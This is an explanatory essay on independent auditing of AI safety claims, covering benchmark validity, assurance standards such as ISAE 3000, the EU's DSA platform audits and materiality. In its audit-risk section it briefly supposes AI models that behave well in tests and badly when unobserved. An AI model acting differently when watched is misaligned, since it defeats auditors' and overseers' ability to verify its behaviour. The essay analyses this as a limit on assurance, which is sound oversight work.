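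Benchmarks that agree only weakly may still be sound. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several dimensions, and that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. They also tested only benchmarks with single-turn tasks and automated scoring, so their results may not apply to longer conversations graded by doctors. But even if every benchmark is sound, a developer can pick the "bias" benchmark on which its model looks best, which makes it hard for an auditor to be neutral.

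The names of scores are also unreliable. According to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, a "safety score" may reflect whether a model leaked anything, how well it did on an equally weighted set of personal safety measures, or how well it did on a weighted measure of medical safety.

Benchmark designers often do little to show that their tests are valid. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness".

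An auditor who learns halfway through an engagement that a benchmark measures the wrong thing must consider withdrawing. If the auditor continues, ISAE 3000 requires a qualified or adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer.

### Where criteria can come from

Criteria may come from law, expert bodies, journals, commercial products or the parties to a single engagement. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are established if the law sets them out, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and they are relevant to the users' needs. An auditor may presume that established criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

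Criteria developed for one engagement are not presumed suitable, and they are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. Ideally, the intended users or the company that hired the auditor will acknowledge that the criteria fit the users' purposes. Otherwise, the auditor may have to do more to assess them. The limits in the chatbot claim are criteria of this kind, so the auditor would want the hospital to agree to them. Publication in a journal does not make a benchmark an established criterion.

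Laws have authority but often lack detail. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that since 1985 the EU has limited product legislation to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. So an auditor who reads in the AI Act that a system must be accurate has to look elsewhere to find out how accurate it must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also vague in places. One measure requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture", which two auditors could easily judge differently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for another measure, on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

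CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, adopted the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Developers who apply it are presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one of the first building blocks, alongside work on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

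EN 18286 provides criteria that an auditor could use to check the chatbot developer's procedures for controlling and documenting its work, but it does not set a limit on how many emergencies the chatbot may miss.

Critics also question whether these standards are drafted transparently. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the work as observers and that it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. It had earlier told the group that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. ANEC, a consumer organisation, did help write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the European Ombudsman's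 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in late November to make the process more open. These concerns do not show that EN 18286 is a poor standard, but they weaken the case for presuming such standards suitable without further checks.

Auditors can also write criteria themselves. Compact argues that they should use professional judgement to adapt criteria such as fairness and reliability to each system, rather than wait for standards. It acknowledges that this can make audits inconsistent with one another, and recommends that auditors start from recognised frameworks and be open about how they chose their criteria.

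Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take a more standardised approach. They wrote a rubric of good practice for every stage of an AI system's life, from idea to monitoring after release. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were encouraging, though the team calls for larger and longer studies. Audit results would be easier to compare if many auditors used one rubric instead of each writing a new one for every client.

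### Auditing a developer against its own framework

Frontier developers can also supply criteria. Many publish a safety framework describing which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework.

The obvious objection to assessing a developer against its own framework is that the developer can write one it is sure to pass. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" and decides for itself what is appropriate can hardly fail. Under ISAE 3000, which reflects the same concern, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria. A similar problem arose in the European audits of platform algorithms when auditors adopted the platforms' own benchmarks.

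Defenders can reply that companies do break their promises, and that outsiders often cannot tell. Brundage and colleagues cite an April 2025 TechCrunch article reporting that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. An auditor could establish whether such a release broke a commitment by comparing it with the framework in force at the time. An auditor with access to the company's records may be the only outsider who can check promises about internal tests or security.

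An auditor can check a developer against its own safety framework if the promises in it are specific. For example, an auditor could find that a developer broke the promise "We will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it." This works less well if the developer can quietly rewrite the promise first, so the auditor should name the version of the framework and report any changes during the audit period. Even then, a favourable opinion would mean only that the developer kept its promises, which could be easier if they were weak.

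Outside rules can make it less circular to audit a developer against its own safety framework. Companies have some choice of accounting methods, but only within a framework that someone else wrote. The EU's code of practice sets similar limits on safety frameworks. According to the European Commission, a developer's framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. An auditor could therefore find that a framework falls short of the code even if the developer follows the framework perfectly. But as long as developers choose their own thresholds for unacceptable danger, they still set the most important criterion themselves.

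### Whether standards can fill the gap

Brown wants researchers, lawyers and standards bodies to develop criteria for safety, robustness and fairness that have the five properties, and he considers this the most valuable work in the field. He expects the gap in criteria to close, as similar gaps did in other fields, though he thinks some claims will always be too new or too specific for standards to cover. In April 2026, Virginia told a legislative commission to study independent verification of AI, including whether measurable metrics for risk are available, and to report by 1 November.

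A more pessimistic view is that nobody can specify safety in advance. Criteria have to describe a failure before an auditor can look for it, and a general-purpose system may fail in ways nobody has thought of. The review by Yu and colleagues gives this view some support. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 searched for new examples of risks researchers already understood. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

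However, these figures cover only what researchers have tried so far, and Yu and colleagues think benchmarks can improve. They recommend open-ended searches for new failures, and they want designers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are complete if they cover what could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions, so they need not cover every possible harm.

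Whether safety can be turned into criteria that can be checked depends on the claim. Doctors and standards bodies could agree on how to count missed emergencies, and in a few years such criteria might be as ordinary as accounting rules. No list of tests could be complete for the claim that a general-purpose system will cause no serious harm of any kind. An auditor could still check how hard the developer searched for unexpected failures, for example how many outside testers it hired and whether it published everything they found. This would only assess the search, and a careful search can still miss failures.

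Incident records could show how much this limitation matters. If most serious harms from medical chatbots are of kinds that published criteria already cover, a hospital can reasonably base most of its decision on those criteria. If new kinds of harm keep appearing, better standards will help less than Brown hopes.

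## The European audits of platform algorithms

European auditors have already had to judge algorithms by criteria almost as vague as "safe". Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they obey the law, including its rules on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. These audits are the largest trial so far of accounting-style assurance for algorithmic systems.

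### How the audits work

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission designates a service as "very large" if a tenth of the EU's population visits it each month, and then enforces the stricter rules itself. These services include TikTok and X, but also Booking.com and the online shop Zalando.

These services have many specific duties, such as labelling advertisements, and one very open-ended duty. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" they create, for example to elections, public health or children, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

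*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the rules for the audits, which come from Article 37 of the DSA and a more detailed Commission regulation of October 2023. The platform hires and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have sold it other services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and relevant algorithmic systems, and may not interfere with the choice of samples.

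The auditor has to reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance:

- "Positive" means that the platform complies.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complies, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements.
- "Negative" means that it does not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes an alternative.

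Most of the auditors work under ISAE 3000, but the Commission chose not to set standard definitions and test methods, so platforms supply many of the benchmarks. For example, the DSA tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, but does not say how often that is. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook blocks users for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. An auditor can check whether Facebook follows this rule without assessing whether seven is a reasonable number.

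### The first reports

The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the services. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

Most conclusions on systemic risk were positive or positive with comments. Albert found that auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork matched the law's formal requirements. A platform must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this extra assessment, but they did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

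Only X received negative conclusions on systemic risk. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers, because the Commission was already investigating them.

Zornetta counted the conclusions in all 19 reports. The table shows eight of the platforms and the totals for all 19:

| Platform (auditor) | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No verdict: under investigation | No verdict: inconclusive |
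|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| YouTube (EY) | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Zalando (Deloitte) | 64 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| All 19 | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

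The auditors reached 1,195 verdicts, and about 89% of them were favourable. But the numbers depend heavily on the auditor. Deloitte's four clients account for 55 of the 57 inconclusive results, while EY and KPMG, with 13 clients between them, had none. It seems more likely that Deloitte was readier to say it lacked evidence than that its clients keep worse records.

Sorting the verdicts also requires judgement. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) classifies 72% of the same year's conclusions as positive, 17% as positive with comments and 11% as negative. These shares match Zornetta's totals if "complied" includes those that were positive with comments and "partly complied" counts as negative. EY, for example, used the category "partial compliance (negative – except for)", which could count as either partial or negative.

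The audits worked best on claims about numbers and deadlines. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to Zalando's internal data and got different figures from those in the company's public transparency report. YouTube must send notices to a public EU database explaining its removals and restrictions, and EY found that 14% of these notices missed YouTube's own four-day benchmark. Auditors found that Booking.com had not reported the accuracy of its content moderation for five official EU languages.

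Auditors also missed errors of this kind. FTI concluded that X complied with its duty to send notices to the database. But X had publicly reported 19,828 automated moderation actions, and Zornetta points out that X did not report using automation in any of its notices in the database. FTI could have found this discrepancy by comparing the two public sources.

### What the YouTube opinion leaves out

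EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) concludes that YouTube complied with the DSA in all material respects, apart from some listed exceptions. In a section on inherent limitations, EY says it examined only certain aspects of some of YouTube's algorithms, and algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended. It therefore declines to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". According to Holznagel, KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

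This may have an innocent explanation, since auditors often test something as evidence without giving a separate opinion on it. In the same report, EY tests YouTube's internal controls but gives no opinion on whether they are effective. EY could be treating the algorithms the same way, as evidence of whether YouTube obeyed the law.

This makes sense for some duties. YouTube has to publish the main parameters of its recommender system. EY inspected the system's code and documentation and found that they matched what YouTube had published. A reader can rely on that conclusion without knowing whether the recommendations are beneficial.

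The exclusion makes much less sense for systemic risk. YouTube must assess how its recommender system contributes to systemic risks and take effective measures against them. EY cannot tell whether YouTube succeeded without judging how the recommender is designed and how it behaves. With that excluded, EY's opinion on these duties is roughly that YouTube had a method for assessing risks, followed it and kept records. Holznagel calls the exclusion a "white flag" and argues that a suspicion that algorithms may not work as intended is a reason to test them.

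Google interpreted the law and set the benchmarks, and EY further narrows its opinion by giving no assurance on the legal interpretations. EY also intends the report only for Google, the Commission and the national regulator. It states that YouTube's users should not rely on the report, although the law requires Google to publish it.

### Four platforms, three duties

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested the same duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first cycle. They chose three duties that depend on algorithms:

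| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are known with reasonable certainty to be minors | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Gave a disclaimer on the wider duty to protect minors, which left age checks unexamined |
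| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract makes the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocks ads that contain forbidden keywords |

EY tested the same duty differently for two clients. On YouTube, it checked whether the settings changed the recommendations but did not report by how much. On Facebook, a setting that did nothing could have passed the test EY described.

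None of the ad tests could rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "people with depression" might still reach them through permitted categories that describe their behaviour.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received less favourable conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims that EY did not support with figures. If this pattern is general, auditors who are frank about the limits of their evidence make their clients look worse than competitors whose auditors are less frank.

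The study covers only four reports, and only their public versions. The confidential annexes may describe better tests. The study also could not verify whether the auditors did what they reported. Even so, most readers have only the public versions.

The study recommends adding tests with simulated users to find out how algorithms behave. An auditor could create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, give both groups the same interests, and compare how many personalised ads they see over several weeks. Checking a platform's own explanations isn't enough. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

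Simulated users are expensive to build for each platform, they do not behave much like real people, and other researchers often cannot replicate the results. Solarova and colleagues want simulated users to supplement conventional audits, which cover many duties unrelated to algorithms.

### X changes its auditor

FTI was the only auditor in the first cycle to find that a platform had failed in its duties on systemic risk. The Commission was already investigating FTI's client, X, over the same duties, but FTI still reached conclusions. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it.

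FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up creates risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said that the law was unclear, the investigation was still going on, and the Commission might disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised its members that in many cases they should not reach conclusions on duties that the Commission is investigating.

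BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025 and follows this advice. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of 75 requirements. For another 14, X reported that no relevant events had occurred, so BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures. These 14 included the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

BDO gave no conclusion on the remaining ten, which include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, avoid manipulative design, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The new auditor therefore did not follow up on FTI's negative findings on systemic risk.

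BDO called its overall opinion "negative", although none of its individual conclusions was negative. According to BDO's own summary of the rules, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten untested requirements. A reader who saw only the word "negative" could easily think BDO had found that X broke the law.

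Albert sees the switch as a way for X to get rid of an inconvenient auditor. The timing is consistent with this, but the public record does not prove the motive. Companies are allowed to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it. AliExpress was the only other platform to change after the first cycle, moving from KPMG to FTI. Whatever X's motive, a platform that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can hire a firm that is likely to give none, and has a clear incentive to do so.

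### The reports of 2025 and 2026

KPMG analysed the 23 reports from the second cycle, including some of its own. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because failing one duty is enough to make it negative. Stripchat's opinion was positive and Snapchat's was positive with comments, while Facebook and Instagram received none because of the investigations. Because nearly all overall opinions are negative, they do not help readers tell a careless platform from a careful one with a single lapse.

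Systemic risk remained difficult. On the main duty to assess it, 32% of the conclusions were positive, 45% were positive with comments, and 5% were negative, while auditors could not reach a conclusion in the other 18% of cases. Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender systems, whereas in 2024 between 13% and 25% had been negative, depending on the duty.

The audits are poor evidence that recommender systems became safer, though they may have. The duties KPMG groups under this heading concern disclosure and user settings, so a platform could improve its results by writing better explanations and giving users another option.

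In autumn 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* (2026). The Commission said that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch. TikTok can still contest this. In 2024, KPMG had given a disclaimer on TikTok's assessment of such risks.

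The Commission has made similar criticisms of Temu, an online marketplace. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. In November it provisionally found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu's controls concentrated on the information in a listing and did too little to check whether the product was safe, a weakness shared by audits that examine only documents.

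The third cycle is under way, but some reports had not come out by 1 December 2026, so there are no complete counts yet. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child-protection procedures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger their privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, which suggests that auditors can judge the substance of a company's decision if they are willing to.

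### Why the auditors held back

The auditors reasonably complain that the law leaves them to define their own criteria. Before the first audits, large firms told the Commission that this would make the results hard to compare and that the auditors' independence might suffer. There was also little precedent for giving reasonable assurance on anything like systemic risk. The Commission left the criteria open anyway. EY's contract with Meta then ruled out giving opinions on what the law means.

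Holznagel replies that an auditor who accepts the platform's reading of the DSA is checking compliance with the platform's rules instead of the law. He admits that auditors who interpreted the law themselves would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he thinks this would help settle what the law requires.

The auditors had more discretion than EY used. A "positive with comments" opinion explicitly allows remarks about a platform's benchmarks. Deloitte did interpret a vague term, "without undue delay", when it found that Zalando had sent some notices to the EU database several weeks late. It concluded that this was too long, whatever the exact limit might be.

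The auditors defend the disclaimers by saying that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. BDO adds that it could not design suitable tests because it did not know the reasons for the proceedings against X or the criteria behind them. This defence has some merit, because a regulator that opens an investigation probably has grounds for concern. But the DSA does not exempt duties under investigation, and FTI reached conclusions about X without the Commission's files. An auditor could also report what its own tests found and warn that the Commission might know more. EY skipped 14 duties in its Facebook audit, though it stated that Facebook had cooperated fully.

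Albert suspects that the auditors are worried about liability but don't say so. A firm that approved a platform's risk management shortly before the Commission fined the platform for it could face legal claims and professional embarrassment. The risk is real, but if auditors avoid giving opinions on any duty where they might be proved wrong, their audits won't help readers with the questions that matter most to them.

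By December 2025 the Commission had not said whether auditors may skip these duties. It has now begun evaluating the whole Act and aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

The record partly supports Brown's view that the assurance framework was sound and only the criteria were missing. Auditors produced specific, checkable findings where a duty involved a number or a deadline, and the new guidelines on minors give them more criteria than they had in 2024.

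But missing criteria don't explain why EY tested the same duty in two different ways, or why X could replace a critical auditor so easily. The framework is also supposed to stop auditors from accepting work without suitable criteria, but the firms accepted it, used their clients' benchmarks and mostly gave favourable conclusions.

### What this means for AI safety claims

A developer's claim that it has "assessed and reduced the serious risks of its model" closely resembles a platform's duty on systemic risk. It is open-ended, it concerns a system that changes often, and the developer would probably write the criteria and pay the auditor. On the European evidence, an auditor could check procedures and documents, give such a claim a favourable opinion, and exclude the model's behaviour in a paragraph on limitations. Anyone relying on such an opinion should look for that paragraph first.

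The audits also show how much depends on what a company includes in its own risk assessment. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to create sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had produced three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a potential risk. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness. An auditor could have caught it by asking whether the list of systems was complete, but BDO reached no conclusion on X's risk assessment.

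AI models are in some ways easier to audit than platforms. A recommender system's output depends on each user's history, so a realistic test may take weeks of simulated browsing. But an auditor can ask a chatbot thousands of questions directly and repeat them after every update.

In other ways, platforms are easier to audit than frontier AI developers. The DSA guarantees auditors access, and the Commission can conduct its own investigations and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Much of what is known about the weaknesses of these audits comes from comparing them with the Commission's findings. If a developer hires an auditor voluntarily and no regulator examines the same system, outsiders may never learn what the auditor missed. Platforms' harms also happen daily and in public, whereas some of the dangers that worry frontier developers have not happened yet.

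A closer comparison will soon be possible, since ChatGPT will need a yearly audit. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine because it can search the web in response to users' prompts. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the stricter duties apply to it from January 2027 and include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The auditor will have to decide whether to test how the chatbot answers a distressed teenager or only check that OpenAI has listed the risk and described a safeguard.

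## How sure the auditor must be, and which errors matter

The DSA requires ChatGPT's auditor to reach reasonable assurance on every duty. In other engagements under ISAE 3000, the auditor and the client can agree on limited assurance, which takes less work and leads to a weaker conclusion. At either level, the auditor has to decide which errors are large or serious enough to matter.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

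Take the developer's claim that version 3.2 of its medical chatbot missed no more than 1% of 1,000 simulated emergencies. An auditor who has reached reasonable assurance states a positive opinion:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement about version 3.2 is correct in all material respects.

An auditor who has reached only limited assurance writes something like this:

> Based on the work we did, we have found nothing that makes us believe the developer's statement is materially misstated.

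An auditor could honestly write the second sentence after looking at rather little. A limited assurance report must therefore summarise the auditor's work and warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000 sets out how the work differs:

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the developer produced its figures | Consider the process, perhaps by asking staff about it | Evaluate the controls over the figures and check that they are in place |
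| Decide where to look | Find the areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
| Gather evidence | Rely more on interviews and comparisons of totals, and check fewer items | Check more items, and test whether the controls work if the opinion depends on them |
| Follow up a surprising figure | Often ask staff to explain it | Seek further evidence, and change the planned tests if the risks look different |

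For limited assurance on the chatbot, the auditor might interview the doctors who graded the replies and compare the miss rate with that of earlier versions. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also have other doctors regrade a large sample, and check that nobody at the company could delete a bad result.

Even under limited assurance, the auditor must follow up on warning signs. ISAE 3000 gives the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate when the criteria permit 10%. The result is within the limit, but so close to it that the auditor may need to do more. The same applies to a chatbot that misses 0.9% of emergencies when the limit is 1%. An auditor who comes to believe that the claim may be materially misstated must keep working until they can settle the matter or report that the evidence is insufficient.

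Limited assurance, the lower level, ranges from "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can represent very different amounts of work. The auditor has to judge how much assurance is enough to be meaningful, which depends partly on what would happen to readers if the conclusion were wrong. Sometimes the consequences would be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful.

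Claims about extreme risks may need more assurance than an auditor can give. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. A wrong conclusion could be disastrous, so readers need reasonable assurance, but the auditor may be unable to get enough evidence for it. Limited assurance would be easier to provide, but the conclusion would not be useful to those readers.

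For less extreme claims, the auditor can combine levels of assurance. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on different aspects of the same information, so an auditor could give reasonable assurance on the number of missed emergencies and limited assurance on how the developer handles complaints.

### The audit risk model

Engagement risk, which financial auditors call audit risk, is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially misstated. It does not include risks to the auditor's own business, such as being sued. It has three components:

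- Inherent risk is the risk that a material misstatement arises in the first place, before anyone applies controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the developer's own checks fail to prevent or correct it.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's work fails to find it.

Only detection risk is directly under the auditor's influence. Auditing textbooks combine the three in a formula:

> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

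Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. The auditor assumes that a material misstatement is certain to arise without controls (inherent risk 1.0) and that the developer's checks catch half of such misstatements (control risk 0.5). Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10, so the auditor needs tests that would miss a material misstatement no more than 10% of the time. If the developer had no useful checks, the limit would fall to 5%. If its checks caught 90% of misstatements, the limit would rise to 50%, and the auditor could do much less testing.

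*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that developers set up internal audit teams that report directly to the board. A good team would reduce control risk.

Assurance standards do not prescribe these percentages. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor assesses the risks using professional judgement and ordinarily cannot put a number on the level of assurance. The formula is useful for showing how the risks are related, but its result is a guess if the three inputs are guesses.

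Even with accurate inputs, audit risk is easy to misread. In 100 engagements with the figures above, the developers' checks would leave 50 claims materially misstated, and the auditors would catch 45 of them and miss five. If the auditors never raise a false alarm, they give favourable opinions on those five claims and on the 50 correct ones. The audit risk is 5%, but about 9% of the favourable opinions are wrong (5 out of 55), and a hospital that has just read a favourable opinion would care more about the second figure.

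Multiplying the risks also understates the audit risk if the developer and the auditor tend to miss the same things. Some AI models may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Suppose that 10 of every 100 misstatements involve behaviour that no test reveals, and that the auditor would find all the others, so the auditor's tests miss 10%. If the developer's tests miss 50%, multiplying the two gives an audit risk of 5%. But the 10 hidden misstatements get past both sets of tests, so the real audit risk is 10%.

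To use the formula correctly, the auditor would have to estimate detection risk only for misstatements that the developer had already missed. In this example, that risk is 20% (10 out of 50). Financial auditors face the same difficulty when a dishonest manager inflates the figures and hides the evidence, but they can ask a bank or a customer for independent confirmation. Often no outsider can confirm how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

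### Materiality in accounts

An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the claim. The auditor considers their needs as a group, and may assume they know something about the subject and read with reasonable care.

For a profitable company, auditors often start by setting materiality at about 5% of pre-tax profit. If a company reports a pre-tax profit of £10 million, the auditor might set materiality at £500,000. An overstatement of £300,000 would be below this threshold, but a second overstatement of £250,000 would bring the total to £550,000, which is above it. If the company then corrected either figure, the auditor could give a favourable opinion.

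Because small errors add up, auditors usually plan their tests around a figure lower than materiality. They also consider the nature of an error, since even a small one may be material if it is deliberate, conceals a breach of the law, or moves a result across an important threshold.

Materiality is the same under limited and reasonable assurance because the same readers need the same information. An error of £500,000 matters equally at both levels, but the auditor is more likely to miss it under limited assurance.

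The 5% rule works because profit is a single quantity. Errors in different parts of the accounts are in the same currency, so the auditor can add them, and errors in opposite directions may offset each other. Once the company corrects the number, the accounts are right.

### One disaster among a million good answers

A chatbot that gives 999,999 good answers and then persuades someone having a heart attack to stay at home has an error rate of 0.0001%, which is negligible by any percentage rule. But the good answers don't offset the bad one, because they do nothing for the patient who died.

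The auditor is looking for errors in the developer's claim, so a fault in the chatbot is a misstatement only if it makes the claim wrong. A developer that accurately reports one death per million conversations has misstated nothing, even if no hospital would buy the product. Reporting no deaths when there was one is a material misstatement, because a hospital might well decide differently if it knew. The developer can correct its report later, but it cannot undo the death or the decisions hospitals made in the meantime.

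When a claim has a pass mark, the size of an error is also a poor guide to whether it matters. Version 3.2 passes if it misses at most 10 of the 1,000 simulated emergencies. If the developer counted nine misses and the auditor's doctors count 11, the difference is only 0.2% of the test, but it makes the claim false. If the counts were two and four, the difference would be the same size and the claim would still be true. Whether this second error is material depends on whether the hospital relies on the count itself or only on the pass mark.

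Materiality applies only to the information that the auditor's report covers. The chatbot claim does not cover drug doses, so a dangerous error about doses would not make the claim materially misstated.

### Severity classes, risk limits and prohibitions

An auditor could replace a single percentage with a different rule for each class of harm. For the chatbot, the auditor could treat any unreported case of death or permanent injury as material. For delays that prolong an illness, an error could be material if it changed whether the chatbot met its limit. For discomfort, the auditor could tolerate an error of a few percent. People already think about medical mistakes in much the same way. But a trivial fault may have the same cause as a serious one. A chatbot that confuses two mild rashes might also confuse a rash with meningitis.

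Safety engineers often set a limit on tolerable risk, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a risk assessment of the whole system that helps define this limit and guides designers in reducing hazards. An auditor could then treat an error as material if it hid that the risk was above the limit.

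A limit on average harm would bring back the problem of netting out. A one in 10,000 chance of one death and a one in 10 million chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.0001 expected deaths. A regulator may reasonably worry much more about the second, so catastrophes probably need their own limits. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Even with a threshold, an auditor must estimate the probability of an event that may never have happened, and ordinary testing gives only weak bounds on rare failures.

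The simplest substitute is a list of prohibitions, with any breach treated as material. Examples are "no one copies the model's weights to an outside server" and "no model goes on sale before the safety team signs off". The auditor does not have to weigh one breach against many days of good behaviour. But the list has to be short. In the European platform audits, a similar rule covers a long list of duties, which is why nearly all the overall opinions are negative.

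ISAE 3000 leaves more room for judgement. In one of its examples, a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaches the tenth. The auditor considers how significant the breached provision is and how it relates to the other nine before deciding whether the company complied with the law as a whole. This avoids failing nearly every company, but two auditors can reach different answers.

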